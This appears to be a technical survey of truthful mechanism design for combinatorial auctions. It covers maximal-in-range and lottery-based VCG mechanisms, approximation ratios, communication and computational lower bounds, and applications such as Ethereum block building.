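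The case for honesty is weaker here than in a truthful mechanism. A buyer who knows of a useful lie can put it in the appeal, so honesty is at least as good as any lie the buyer knows how to find, though an undiscovered lie may be better. Honest reporting is an equilibrium in the usual sense only if the final allocation is the best in the algorithm's range. A buyer might also lie to improve the results of other buyers' appeals. Nisan and Ronen's basic proof avoids this problem by assuming that buyers study only the algorithm. With a longer time limit for running appeals, the proof extends to buyers who also consider a limited collection of possible appeals. Nisan and Ronen had not tested the mechanism with real bidders.

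### Selling identical units in blocks

A maximal-in-range mechanism doesn't need such assumptions, because it is ordinary VCG with fewer allocations to choose from. The designer has to find a range that is small enough to search completely but always contains a good allocation.

Dobzinski and Nisan (2014), in *Mechanisms for Multi-Unit Auctions*, restrict the allocations of $m$ identical units among $n$ buyers with any valuations. Even asking a buyer about every quantity takes too long if $m$ is in the billions, so they divide the supply into $n^2$ equal blocks, plus one smaller block for any remainder, and sell only whole blocks. With ten buyers and a million units, there are 100 blocks of 10,000 units, so each buyer answers 100 questions instead of a million.

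Dynamic programming finds the best allocation of the blocks by adding one buyer at a time. Let $b$ be the number of units in a block, and let $V(i,q)$ be the greatest total value that the first $i$ buyers can get from at most $q$ blocks. If there is no remainder,

$$V(i,q)=\max_{0\le q'\le q}\big[v_i(q'b)+V(i-1,q-q')\big].$$

Here $q'$ is the number of blocks that buyer $i$ receives, and $V(0,q)=0$.

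For example, suppose 900 units are for sale to three buyers, in nine blocks of 100. The first buyer needs at least 350 units and values them at 12. The second values each unit at 0.02, up to 500 units. The third needs at least 300 units and values them at 9. The first two rows of the calculation are:

| Blocks available | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
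| First buyer only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| First two buyers | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 |

The third buyer needs three blocks, which leaves six for the others. Welfare is then $9+16=25$, compared with 22 if the third buyer gets nothing. The buyers therefore receive four, two and three blocks, and the third pays $22-16=6$. If the seller could divide blocks, the first buyer would need only 350 units, which would leave 250 for the second and raise welfare to 26.

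The approximation ratio is at most 2. The proof is simplest when $n^2$ divides $m$. Let $j$ be the buyer who receives the most units in the best unrestricted allocation, so $j$ receives at least $m/n$ units.

- If buyer $j$ contributes at least half of the welfare, giving every block to $j$ preserves that half.
- Otherwise, the other buyers contribute more than half. Take away buyer $j$'s units and round each of the other buyers' quantities up to a whole number of blocks. The rounding needs fewer than $m/n^2$ extra units per buyer, or $m/n$ in total, so the units taken from $j$ are enough. None of the other buyers loses any value.

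The ratio can be exactly 2. Suppose there are eight units, one buyer wants three and another wants five, and each values that quantity at 10. If the units are sold in four blocks of two, the buyers need two and three blocks, so the seller can serve only one of them.

Dobzinski and Nisan's mechanism can bring the ratio arbitrarily close to 1 if each buyer can describe their valuation as a short list of quantities and values. In its range, up to $t$ buyers receive exact quantities, and everyone else receives blocks of the remaining units. The proof gives exact quantities to the $t$ buyers who contribute most to the best allocation. To make room for rounding, it drops one of the other buyers, who contributes at most $1/(t+1)$ of the welfare. The ratio is therefore at most $(t+1)/t$, or about 1.11 for $t=9$. The mechanism must try every group of up to $t$ buyers with every combination of their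 listed quantities, so its running time grows exponentially with $t$.

Without such lists, a maximal-in-range mechanism needs communication of at least order $m$ to guarantee more than half the optimal total value, even with two buyers. If its range omits some way of dividing all the units between them, each buyer may have value 1 for their share in that division and 0 for anything less. The mechanism then achieves a total value of at most 1, when 2 was possible. If its range includes every such division, the mechanism must find the exact optimum, which requires communication proportional to $m$.

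For subadditive valuations, the corresponding limit is 4/3, and Dobzinski and Nisan come arbitrarily close to it. To prove the limit, they change the example so that the desired quantity is worth 2 and any smaller positive quantity is worth 1. The best welfare is then 4, and a mechanism that omits the right division achieves at most 3.

### One item each, or everything to one buyer

When the items differ, a block may combine items that different buyers want. In 2005, Dobzinski, Nisan and Schapira proposed another range for subadditive buyers. It contains every allocation that gives all the items to one buyer and every allocation that gives each buyer at most one item.

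To find the best of these allocations, the seller asks each buyer for the value of each single item and of the whole set. This takes $m+1$ questions per buyer, or 101 for a hundred items. A fast matching algorithm finds the best way to give out single items, and the seller compares the total value of that allocation with the highest value any buyer gives for the whole set.

The ratio is at most $2\sqrt m$. To prove this, we divide the buyers in the best unrestricted allocation into those who receive at least $\sqrt m$ items and those who receive fewer.

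- There are at most $\sqrt m$ buyers with large bundles. If they contribute at least half of the welfare, one of them contributes at least $1/(2\sqrt m)$ of it. Giving all the items to that buyer is in the range.
- Otherwise, the buyers with small bundles contribute more than half. Each of them has fewer than $\sqrt m$ items, so by subadditivity their best single item is worth at least $1/\sqrt m$ of their bundle. Giving each of them that item preserves at least $1/(2\sqrt m)$ of the welfare, and no two of them need the same item.

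With complements, the second step can fail because every single item may be worthless.

Although the range has two parts, the seller must calculate payments over the whole range. Suppose Ada values each of two telescope slots at 6 and both at 12, while Ben wants just one slot and values either at 5. If both are honest, Ada gets both slots, because 12 exceeds $6+5$. Now suppose the seller calculates payments using only the part that contains the winning allocation. Ben can report 7 for the evening slot, which raises the total for giving them one slot each to 13, so he gets the evening and Ada gets the morning. In this part of the range each buyer gets at most one slot, so Ada would get a value of 6 with or without Ben. Ben therefore pays nothing and gains 5 by lying.

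Over the combined range, Ada would get both slots if Ben were absent. Ben therefore pays $12-6=6$ for a slot worth 5 to him, so lying leaves him 1 worse off.

### Bundling items when buyers have complements

For general valuations, Holzman and colleagues proposed in 2004 that the seller divide the items into about $\log m$ equal bundles and find the best allocation of whole bundles. This leaves only about $m$ sets that a buyer could receive. The approximation ratio is of order $m/\sqrt{\log m}$.

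A bad partition can reduce welfare. For example, say the seller bundles six items as $\{1,2\}$, $\{3,4\}$ and $\{5,6\}$, and three buyers want $\{1,3\}$, $\{4,5\}$ and $\{2,6\}$, each at value 1. Each buyer needs two of the three bundles, so any two buyers need a bundle in common, and the seller can serve only one buyer. The seller could have served all three by bundling the pairs they want, but must choose the bundles before seeing the reports.

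Fast algorithms that ignore incentives achieve a ratio of order $\sqrt m$ for general valuations. In 2007, Dobzinski asked in *Better Mechanisms for Combinatorial Auctions via Maximal-in-Range Algorithms?* whether a fast maximal-in-range algorithm could match this ratio.

Qiu and Weinberg improve the bundling method by preparing many partitions in advance. Each buyer may receive any combination of bundles from any one partition, as long as the buyers' sets do not overlap. With enough partitions, for any group of about $\log m$ items, at least one partition puts each item in a different bundle. The mechanism can therefore allocate the most important $\log m$ items optimally, which improves the ratio to order $m/\log m$. A related range, which applies this method within larger groups of items, achieves a ratio of order $\sqrt{m/\log m}$ for subadditive buyers.

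### Limits on computation

Some valuations take few numbers to describe but make the best allocation hard to find. Under a capped-additive valuation, for example, a bundle is worth the sum of its items' values, up to a fixed cap. Suppose two buyers have the same item values, and each has a cap equal to half the total value of all the items. Welfare is highest if both buyers reach their caps, which requires dividing the items into two groups of equal total value. Finding such a division is NP-hard.

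Mossel, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2009) prove in *VC v. VCG* that maximal-in-range mechanisms cannot avoid this difficulty by accepting a slightly worse allocation. With two capped-additive buyers, no fast mechanism of this kind can have a ratio below 2 by any fixed margin if it must sell every item. Giving all the items to the buyer who values them most already achieves a ratio of 2. If the mechanism may leave items unsold, the paper's lower bound is 4/3.

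Their proof for mechanisms that sell every item has three steps:

1. Split the items between two buyers at random. Any fixed allocation in the range agrees with the split on about half of the items, and the chance that it agrees on noticeably more than half is exponentially small. To be close to every possible split, the range must therefore contain exponentially many allocations.
2. A range this large must "shatter" a fairly large set of items, meaning that it contains allocations that divide the set between the buyers in every possible way.
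3. If the buyers care only about the items in the shattered set, the mechanism must find the best division of them. It therefore solves a smaller version of the original NP-hard problem exactly.

The result assumes that NP has no polynomial-size circuits, which is stronger than the usual assumption that P differs from NP. The argument requires the stronger assumption because the shattered set may be hard to find, but a circuit designed for a particular number of items could have it built in.

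### Limits on communication

Even with unlimited computing power, the buyers must communicate enough about their valuations for the mechanism to find the best allowed allocation. Qiu and Weinberg study how the best approximation ratio of a maximal-in-range mechanism depends on the amount of communication. If the buyers may exchange $2^k$ bits, this ratio is of order $m/k$ for general valuations and between orders $\sqrt{m/(k\log(m/k))}$ and $\sqrt{m/k}$ for submodular valuations.

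The next table gives the results for communication that is polynomial in $m$. Expressions containing $m$ leave out constant factors.

| Valuations | Best ratio ignoring incentives | Achieved by a maximal-in-range mechanism | Lower bound for all such mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | $\sqrt m$ | $m/\log m$ | $m/\log m$ |
| Subadditive | 2 | $\sqrt{m/\log m}$ | $\sqrt m/\log m$ |
| XOS | 1.58 | $\sqrt{m/\log m}$ | $\sqrt m/\log m$ |
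| Submodular | between 1.22 and 1.58 | $\sqrt{m/\log m}$ | $\sqrt m/\log m$ |

The answer to Dobzinski's question is therefore no. For submodular buyers, even a mechanism that only chooses between giving buyers one item each and giving one buyer everything is within a factor of about $\log m$ of the best possible maximal-in-range mechanism.

No known deterministic truthful mechanism with polynomial communication does better. Qiu and Weinberg rule out any such improvement for fast mechanisms whose buyers can describe their valuations briefly, assuming that no algorithm, even a randomised one, can solve certain logical problems much faster than exhaustive search.

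Much less is known when communication is the only limit. Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang (2025), in *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders*, write that few lower bounds for deterministic truthful mechanisms are stronger than those for ordinary algorithms, and that these few apply only in restricted settings. One of them is the bound of about 2.73 for three buyers described earlier. Qiu and colleagues show that with many buyers of the same kinds, even algorithms that ignore incentives cannot beat 3 with polynomial communication, so in that setting the 2.73 bound no longer separates truthful mechanisms from ordinary algorithms.

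### Dominant strategies in interactive auctions

When buyers submit complete valuations at the same time, a truthful report is optimal whatever the others do. But in an auction with several rounds, a buyer can react to what others have already said, and two notions of truthfulness are no longer equivalent.

Suppose Ada and Ben bid for one item in turn, and the higher bidder wins and pays the lower bid. Ada values the item at 10 and bids first. If Ben always bids his own value, Ada does best by bidding hers. But Ben might bid 9 if Ada bids 10, and 0 if she bids 12. Bidding honestly would then give Ada a utility of 1, while bidding 12 would give her 10.

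This auction is truthful in the ex-post sense, meaning that honesty is optimal as long as the other bidders follow their instructions for some valuation. In a dominant-strategy mechanism, honesty is optimal however the others behave, even if they react in ways that do not correspond to any valuation, as Ben does. Sealed bids would make honesty a dominant strategy here, but with many items, complete valuations may be too long to submit.

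Qiu (2026), in *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited*, shows how much the stricter requirement costs. The results apply to deterministic, individually rational mechanisms that never pay buyers. If such a mechanism has dominant strategies and uses at most $2^\gamma$ bits, its ratio must be at least of the following order:

| Valuations | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| General | $m/\gamma$ |
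| XOS | $(m/\gamma)^{1/5}$ |
| Gross substitutes | $(m/\gamma)^{1/7}$ |

The bound for general valuations is the best possible, because Qiu and Weinberg's bundling mechanism achieves it. The mechanism can send all its questions to the buyers at the same time, so no buyer can react to another's answers.

For gross substitutes valuations, an interactive protocol can find the exact optimum with polynomial communication, so VCG is efficient and truthful in the ex-post sense. If truthfulness must hold in dominant strategies, however, no mechanism with polynomial communication can guarantee a constant ratio for all $m$. This bound applies only to very large auctions, because the argument rules out ratios up to $(m/\gamma)^{1/7}/800$, which exceeds 1 only when $m/\gamma$ is greater than about $2\times10^{20}$.

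The proof builds on the problem with Ben's reactions. To keep such reactions from making a lie profitable, a mechanism must get buyers to commit to much of their behaviour in their first messages. Qiu uses this to convert a good dominant-strategy mechanism into a good protocol with only one round of simultaneous messages. He then constructs an auction that is too hard for such protocols. The buyers form groups, and each group has a special set of items that only one member values highly. Each buyer has an exponentially long list of possible sets and doesn't know which is the special one, so a short message is unlikely to reveal who should get it.

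For general valuations, the best possible ratio is therefore of order $m/\log m$ for a deterministic mechanism with polynomial communication that has dominant strategies or is maximal-in-range. The same limit applies if the mechanism can query only the values of particular bundles, or if it must run fast. No comparable lower bound is known for ex-post truthful mechanisms without any of these restrictions.

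### Building blocks on Ethereum

*Boost+* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a restricted range to Ethereum, a blockchain on which people trade digital assets. Every 12 seconds, one participant, the proposer, may add a block of transactions. Their order matters because a trade that exploits a price difference is worthless once someone else has made it. Traders called searchers submit bundles of transactions with bids, and firms called builders assemble them into blocks. Some searchers send their bundles to only one builder, which helps that builder win. As of August 2025, two builders produced most of the blocks.

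Boost+ would collect the bundles inside secure hardware and give every building algorithm access to all of them. The number of possible blocks grows exponentially with the number of bundles, so exact VCG is impractical. A baseline algorithm therefore searches a set of candidate blocks that may depend on the bundles' contents but not on their bids:

1. Put bundles that interact, such as two trades in the same market, in the same conflict group.
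2. In a group of fewer than eight bundles, try every order.
3. In a larger group, use a shortcut if one applies. For example, if all the bundles compete for the same opportunity, choose the single best one.
4. If no shortcut applies, select seven bundles by a fixed rule that ignores bids, and try every order of those.
5. Combine the best results from all the groups.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the payments with two bundles whose bids depend on their position:

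| Block | Bid of bundle 1 | Bid of bundle 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundle 1 only | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Bundle 2 only | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Bundle 1, then bundle 2 | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Bundle 2, then bundle 1 | 100 | 50 | 150 |

The last block wins. Bundle 1 pays $80-50=30$, because bundle 2 could have been worth 80 in another block. Bundle 2 pays $100-100=0$. When calculating what the others could have had, the mechanism ignores a bundle's bid but can still include the bundle in the block. If it removed the bundle, bundle 2 would pay $40-100=-60$, since bundle 1 is worth only 40 without it, and the proposer would have to cover the 60.

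With the baseline algorithm alone, the mechanism is truthful for searchers. Boost+ also lets builders submit their own algorithms. If the highest builder's bid exceeds the baseline block's total, that builder wins and pays the larger of that total and the second-highest builder's bid. Honesty is therefore optimal for builders, as in a second-price auction with a reserve price.

Searchers can lose the guarantee when a builder wins, because the builder's algorithm may use bids to decide which blocks to consider. Each searcher pays their bid minus a refund calculated from the baseline algorithm. A bundle that the baseline block leaves out gets no refund, so if the builder's block includes it, its owner pays the full bid and may gain by bidding less. But Boost+ always includes bundles that don't interact with any others and refunds their bids in full, so their owners have no reason to lie.

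Zhang and colleagues compared the baseline algorithm with three existing ones on historical data for 10,000 blocks. The baseline produced the most valuable block in 53.2% of cases. In the other cases, its median shortfall was 8.6%. For blocks worth more than 1 ether, Ethereum's currency, it produced the most valuable block only about 5% of the time, mainly because it considers only seven bundles from a large conflict group when no shortcut applies, while the greedy algorithms can include many more. If builders submitted these algorithms, they would usually win the most valuable blocks, and searchers in those blocks would often have a reason to underbid.

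## Using lotteries over allocations

The mechanisms in the previous section choose one allocation from a fixed set. A designer can sometimes get closer to the best welfare by instead fixing a set of lotteries over allocations. The mechanism then chooses one lottery from the set and draws the allocation from it. Such mechanisms are truthful in expectation.

### Maximising expected welfare

Dobzinski and Dughmi call an algorithm maximal-in-distributional-range if the designer fixes a set $R$ of lotteries over allocations before seeing any report, and the algorithm always chooses a lottery in $R$ with the greatest expected reported welfare. Let $v_i(L)$ be buyer $i$'s expected value under lottery $L$. The algorithm chooses

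$$D\in\arg\max_{L\in R}\ \sum_i v_i(L)$$

and draws the allocation from $D$. Buyer $i$ pays the externality payment, measured in expected values:

$$p_i=\max_{L\in R}\sum_{j\neq i}v_j(L)-\sum_{j\neq i}v_j(D).$$

Honesty is optimal for the same reason as under ordinary VCG. Buyer $i$'s expected utility is $v_i(D)+\sum_{j\neq i}v_j(D)$ minus a term that the buyer's report doesn't affect, and an honest report makes the algorithm maximise this sum over $R$.

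Dobzinski and Dughmi use such lotteries to sell $m$ identical units. Each lottery delivers one particular allocation with a fixed probability, called its weight, and otherwise delivers nothing. The weight starts at $1-\varepsilon$ and rises by a small factor for every power of 2 that divides all the buyers' quantities, so rounder allocations get higher weights. With 64 units, two buyers and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the split (47, 17) has weight 0.9 and (48, 16) has weight about 0.955, so (47, 17) is chosen over (48, 16) only if its welfare is at least 6% higher.

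These weights make the best lottery easy to find. A quantity is a breakpoint for a buyer if the buyer's value first passes another power of $1+\delta$ there, for a small $\delta$. If a buyer received many more units than their last breakpoint, the seller could use the excess to round up the other buyers' quantities. This would reduce total value by a factor of at most $1+\delta$ but raise the weight by a factor of $1+2\delta$. Every quantity in the best lottery is therefore at or near a breakpoint, and each buyer has few breakpoints. The approximation ratio can be arbitrarily close to 1, whereas fast maximal-in-range mechanisms cannot achieve a ratio below 2.

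### The Lavi-Swamy construction

A more general method comes from Lavi and Swamy, in *Truthful and Near-Optimal Mechanism Design via Linear Programming*. It starts by pretending that the seller can give out fractions of bundles. Let $x_{i,S}$ be the fraction of bundle $S$ that buyer $i$ receives, and suppose that half a bundle is worth half as much as the whole. The fractional problem is to maximise

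$$\sum_{i,S}v_i(S)\,x_{i,S}$$

subject to two limits: each buyer's fractions add up to at most 1, and the seller gives out at most one unit of each item. This is a linear program. The seller can solve it quickly if the valuations have short descriptions, or if buyers can answer demand queries, which ask for their favourite bundle at given item prices.

The best fractional welfare may exceed the best welfare from whole bundles. The integrality gap is the largest possible ratio between the two, over all valuations. The mechanism needs a number $\alpha$ at least as large as this gap, and works as follows:

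1. Find the best fractional solution $x^*$.
2. Compute the VCG payments $p_i$ for the fractional problem, which requires solving it again without each buyer.
3. Divide all the fractions and payments by $\alpha$.
4. Find a lottery over whole allocations in which buyer $i$ receives bundle $S$ with probability exactly $x^*_{i,S}/\alpha$.
5. Draw one allocation. If buyer $i$ receives $S$, charge $p_i\,v_i(S)/v_i(x^*)$, using the reported values. If the buyer receives nothing, charge nothing.

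Buyer $i$'s expected value is $v_i(x^*)/\alpha$ and the expected payment is $p_i/\alpha$, so the buyer's expected utility is their utility in the fractional problem divided by $\alpha$. Buyers maximise it by reporting truthfully, because VCG is truthful for the fractional problem. An honest buyer never pays more than their bundle is worth, because $p_i\le v_i(x^*)$. Expected welfare is the best fractional welfare divided by $\alpha$, so the approximation ratio is at most $\alpha$.

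The mechanism is maximal-in-distributional-range. Its range consists of one lottery for every fractional solution divided by $\alpha$, and dividing by $\alpha$ does not change which solution is best.

### Three buyers who want overlapping pairs

Suppose items A, B and C are for sale. Buyer 1 wants A and B, buyer 2 wants B and C, and buyer 3 wants A and C. The seller knows which pair each buyer wants, but not the buyers' true values, which are 3, 2 and 2. Any two pairs share an item, so only one buyer can receive a whole pair, and the best welfare is 3. The best fractional solution gives each buyer half of their pair, for a total welfare of 3.5.

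Without buyer 1, the others could get a total of 2, which is what they get in the fractional solution, so buyer 1 pays nothing. Without buyer 2, the others could get 3, but they get only $1.5+1=2.5$ in that solution. Buyer 2 therefore pays 0.5, and so does buyer 3.

The integrality gap is 3/2. Half of each pair is worth $(v_1+v_2+v_3)/2$, which is at most 3/2 times the largest value, with equality when the values are equal. Dividing by 3/2 gives:

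| | Value of pair | Fractional share | Fractional payment | Chance of winning | Payment on winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 | 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Buyer 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Buyer 3 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 |

The seller picks one of the three buyers at random and gives that buyer their pair. Expected welfare is $7/3$, so the ratio in this case is $9/7\approx1.29$.

Buyer 2 gets the same lottery from any report between 1 and 5 and never wins with a report below 1. If buyer 2 reports more than 5, the fractional solution gives buyer 2 the whole pair, and the mechanism delivers it with probability 2/3 at a price of 3. A buyer who values the pair at 2 would then lose 1 on each win.

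For these values, the best fractional allocation has only $7/6$ times the welfare of the best whole allocation. The seller still cannot divide the fractional allocation by $7/6$, because each buyer would then have to win with probability $3/7$, and these probabilities add up to more than 1.

The gap is larger when buyers may want any bundle. Suppose one buyer values any single item at 1 and another values only the full set of three at 1. The seller can satisfy only one of them, for a total of 1. A fractional solution can give the first buyer a third of each item and the second buyer two thirds of the set, for a total of $5/3$.

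### Why the factor must not vary

The seller withholds the items a third of the time even when the fractional solution gives one buyer a whole pair, because otherwise a buyer could gain by misreporting. Suppose the seller divides by 3/2 only when the fractional solution splits the pairs, and buyer 2's true value is 4.5. An honest report gives buyer 2 a one-third chance of winning at a price of 1, for an expected utility of $3.5/3\approx1.17$. If buyer 2 reports 6 instead, they receive the pair for certain at a price of 3, for a utility of 1.5.

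Lying benefits buyer 2 because it changes the factor that divides their utility. The same problem arises if the factor differs between bundles, since a buyer could then lie to get a bundle with a smaller factor. A separate constant for each buyer would keep honesty optimal, as long as the designer fixed it in advance and also divided that buyer's payment by it. But a single factor is simpler, and the largest constant would determine the guarantee anyway.

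Because the factor is fixed, buyers can go without items even when the seller could easily satisfy them all. If $\alpha=10$ and ten buyers each want a different item, each has only a 1/10 chance of getting theirs.

### Finding the lottery

If no suitable lottery existed, there would be weights, one for each buyer and bundle, under which $x^*/\alpha$ had a greater total weight than every whole allocation. But if we treat these weights as valuations, then by the definition of the gap, some whole allocation has at least $1/\alpha$ of the greatest fractional weight. It therefore has at least as much weight as $x^*/\alpha$, which is a contradiction. Some weights may be negative, but the seller can withhold those bundles, because removing a bundle from an allocation leaves it feasible.

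The argument also shows how to find the lottery. Lavi and Swamy require an approximation algorithm that always finds a whole allocation worth at least $1/\alpha$ of the fractional optimum. They run it repeatedly, with different weights supplied by the ellipsoid method, until it has produced enough allocations to build the lottery. The number of possible allocations is exponential, but the lottery needs only polynomially many.

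The ellipsoid method is slow in practice. *Towards More Practical Linear Programming-based Techniques for Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Elbassioni, Mehlhorn and Ramezani, 2014) replaces it with a simpler procedure that repeatedly adjusts the weights, adding an allocation to the lottery each time. If $x^*$ has $s$ non-zero fractions, this takes at most $s\lceil\varepsilon^{-2}\ln s\rceil$ runs of the approximation algorithm and raises the ratio to $\alpha(1+4\varepsilon)$. For $s=20$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is at most 6,000 runs and a ratio of $1.4\alpha$. *Fast Convex Decomposition for Truthful Social Welfare Approximation* (Kraft, Fadaei and Bichler, 2014) achieves a ratio of $\alpha(1+\varepsilon)$, but the number of runs grows with $s^2$.

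Both methods find a lottery that matches the slightly smaller fractions exactly, so reporting honestly is still optimal. If the seller can solve the fractional problem only approximately, Elbassioni and colleagues guarantee only that an honest report gives a buyer nearly the greatest expected utility, and an honest buyer may occasionally lose money.

### Ratios and real copies

For general valuations, the ratio is of order $\sqrt m$, which matches the best fast algorithms that ignore incentives. Maximal-in-range mechanisms without lotteries cannot do better than order $m/\log m$. For identical units, the general method gives a ratio of 2, which is worse than the ratio from Dobzinski and Dughmi's specialised lotteries.

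The ratio falls quickly if the seller has several copies of each item and each buyer wants at most one copy of each. With $B$ copies, Lavi and Swamy achieve a ratio of order $m^{1/(B+1)}$. Ignoring constant factors, the ratio for a million kinds of item is 1,000 with one copy of each, 100 with two and 10 with five. The ratio is $1+\varepsilon$ when $B$ is at least $\log m$ times a constant that depends on $\varepsilon$.

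Randomised rounding shows why about $\log m$ copies are enough. The seller reduces all the fractions slightly, then draws a bundle for each buyer independently, using the reduced fractions as probabilities. The expected demand for each item is then a little below $B$. Demand rarely rises far above its average, and the chance of overselling a given item falls exponentially with $B$. With order $\log m$ copies, the seller is therefore unlikely to oversell any of the $m$ items.

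These copies must actually exist. With two copies of each item, the seller in the example could give all three buyers their pairs. If the second copies existed only in the computation, the seller would have promised six items while holding three, and would need another step to decide what each buyer receives.

### Convex rounding

The Lavi-Swamy construction doesn't benefit from knowing that valuations are submodular. Good approximation algorithms exist for submodular buyers, but step 4 needs one that works for arbitrary weights. *From Convex Optimization to Randomized Mechanisms* (Dughmi, Roughgarden and Yan, 2011) instead fixes a random procedure for rounding fractional solutions to whole allocations, then chooses the fractional solution that gives the greatest expected welfare after rounding. The result is always maximal-in-distributional-range, but the rounding procedure must be chosen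 so that this optimisation is easy.

Suppose two buyers each want one of two items and value either at 1. Let $a$ and $b$ be buyer 1's fractions of the two items, with the rest going to buyer 2. If the seller assigned each item independently, using these fractions as probabilities, expected welfare would be $1+a+b-2ab$. This is 2 at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, but 1.5 at the midpoint between them. With many items, welfare can have a huge number of peaks, and finding the highest can be as hard as the original problem.

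Dughmi and colleagues instead give item $j$ to buyer $i$ with probability $1-e^{-x_{ij}}$, where $x_{ij}$ is the buyer's fraction of that item, and leave the item unsold with the remaining probability. In the example, expected welfare becomes

$$\big(1-e^{-(a+b)}\big)+\big(1-e^{-(2-a-b)}\big),$$

which has no separate peaks. It is greatest when $a+b=1$, where it equals $2(1-1/e)\approx1.26$.

This works for all coverage valuations. For example, each item might be an advertising slot that reaches a certain set of people, with a bundle worth the number of people it reaches at least once. The probability that a buyer reaches a particular person is

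$$1-\exp\Big(-\sum_{j\in C}x_{ij}\Big),$$

where $C$ is the set of slots that reach that person. This function is concave, meaning that its value at an average of two points is at least the average of its values there. A sum of concave functions is also concave, so a standard convex optimisation method can find the best solution.

The ratio is at most $e/(e-1)\approx1.58$. If the seller starts from the best whole allocation, each buyer keeps each of their items independently with probability $1-1/e$. For a submodular buyer, the kept items are worth on average at least $1-1/e$ of the original bundle's value. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm has a better ratio for coverage valuations, even if it ignores incentives.

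The rounding has to discard items even when the fractional solution is already whole. If it left whole allocations unchanged, finding the best fractional solution would also solve the original NP-hard problem.

The optimisation needs a buyer's expected value when each item arrives independently with a given probability. This is easy to calculate for explicitly listed coverage valuations. For some other valuations the method covers, it is hard, so the seller must estimate it by asking for the values of random bundles. *An approximately truthful-in-expectation mechanism for combinatorial auctions using value queries* (Dughmi, Roughgarden and colleagues, 2011) shows that with these estimates the ratio can still be arbitrarily close to $e/(e-1)$, but an honest report guarantees a buyer only a $1-\varepsilon$ fraction of the greatest possible expected utility.

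### The limit for submodular buyers

Convex rounding does not extend to all submodular valuations. Dughmi and Vondrák (2011), in *Limitations of Randomized Mechanisms for Combinatorial Auctions*, give an example with two large, equal groups of items. If a buyer receives fractions $a$ and $b$ of the two groups, the value is

$$1-\max\{1-2a,0\}\cdot\max\{1-2b,0\},$$

so half of either group is enough for the full value of 1. If the fractional solution gives the buyer all of one group, rounding delivers about 63% of it, and the value is 1. If it gives the buyer half of every item, rounding delivers about 39% of each group, and the value is only about 0.95. The midpoint between two solutions worth 1 is therefore worth less than either, so the function is not concave.

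Dughmi and Vondrák prove that no other lotteries avoid this problem when the seller can ask buyers only for the values of particular bundles. For some constant $\gamma>0$, no mechanism that is truthful in expectation, even approximately, can have a ratio better than $m^\gamma$ with polynomially many such queries. Algorithms that need not be truthful achieve $e/(e-1)$ with the same queries. The proof uses valuations like the one in the example. If the seller doesn't know which items belong to which group, most bundles it asks about contain nearly equal fractions of both groups, so it learns little about the groups from the answers.

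*An Impossibility Result for Truthful Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Valuations* (2010) gives an earlier limit of this kind. For a group that must choose a fixed number of public projects from a list of $m$, the result rules out ratios better than about $\sqrt m$.

### Buyers who dislike risk

According to *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanisms for MMS Approximation* (2026), mechanism design standardly assumes that buyers care only about their average utility. Buyers who dislike risk may gain by lying, as in the single-buyer lottery described earlier. This can also happen in the example with three pairs. Suppose buyer 2 again values the pair at 4.5. Under the correct Lavi-Swamy mechanism, reporting honestly gives a one-third chance of gaining 3.5, while reporting 6 gives a two-thirds chance of gaining 1.5. Honesty has the higher average gain, 1.17 against 1, but a sufficiently cautious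 buyer would prefer to lie.

*Mechanisms for Risk Averse Agents, Without Loss* (Dughmi and Peres, 2012) shows that the seller can fix this by insuring the buyers. The allocation rule stays the same, but each buyer pays their reported value for what they receive, minus the expected utility that the original mechanism would give an honest buyer with that report. Expected payments don't change, and an honest buyer has the same utility in every outcome. In the example, an honest buyer 2 pays 3.33 on winning and receives 1.17 on losing, so their utility is always 1.17. If buyer 2 reports 6, their utility is 0.5 on winning and 2 on losing. The average is still 1, but the lie now adds risk instead of reducing it. No risk-averse buyer gains from lying, and the seller doesn't need to know how much each buyer dislikes risk.

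Dughmi and Peres conclude that risk aversion no longer justifies insisting on universal truthfulness. However, unlike a universally truthful mechanism, the insurance requires the seller to pay losing buyers and calculate each buyer's expected utility, and it doesn't protect against buyers who enjoy risk. Expected utility is easy to calculate for the Lavi-Swamy mechanism, but convex rounding has no general formula for it, and random sampling may not be accurate enough.

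### Universally truthful posted prices

Posted prices, which the auctions for buyers with budgets also used, are a simple way to achieve universal truthfulness. Buyers arrive one at a time and take their favourite bundle from what is left. Honesty is optimal for them whatever random choices the seller made in setting the prices.

The prices are hard to choose. With one item and independently distributed values, the seller can use a price $p$ at which the item sells with probability 1/2. Expected revenue is then $p/2$. Each buyer finds the item unsold with probability at least 1/2, so the buyers' expected utilities add up to at least half of $\mathbf{E}[\max_i v_i]-p$. Revenue and utility together are therefore at least half the expected highest value, which gives a ratio of 2.

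Rubinstein and Singla (2026), in *Improved Combinatorial Auctions with and without Samples*, extend this idea to XOS buyers and many items. Their prices are random, and each item sells about half the time on average. To find them, the seller simulates sales to sampled buyers and adjusts each item's price separately. If buyers have independent valuations and arrive in a known order, on the order of $\log\log m$ samples from each buyer's distribution are enough for a ratio of $2+\varepsilon$. No mechanism can guarantee a ratio below 2 in this setting, even with a single item and no incentive problem.

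Without samples, Rubinstein and Singla achieve a ratio of order $\log\log m$ for any XOS valuations, which include all submodular ones. Their mechanism processes the buyers in random order and chooses at random between pricing the items separately and setting one price for the whole set. The previous best ratio, from 2021, was of order $(\log\log m)^2$. Ignoring constant factors, $\log\log m$ is 4 for 65,536 items, while $\sqrt m$ is 256.

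For two submodular buyers, Qiu gives a universally truthful mechanism with a ratio of about 1.618. No such mechanism with polynomial communication was previously known to achieve a ratio below 2. Qiu's mechanism gives away some of the items at random, then asks both buyers how much each remaining item would add to what they hold. The higher bidder for an item may buy it at the lower bid, and each buyer takes their favourite bundle from the items offered to them.

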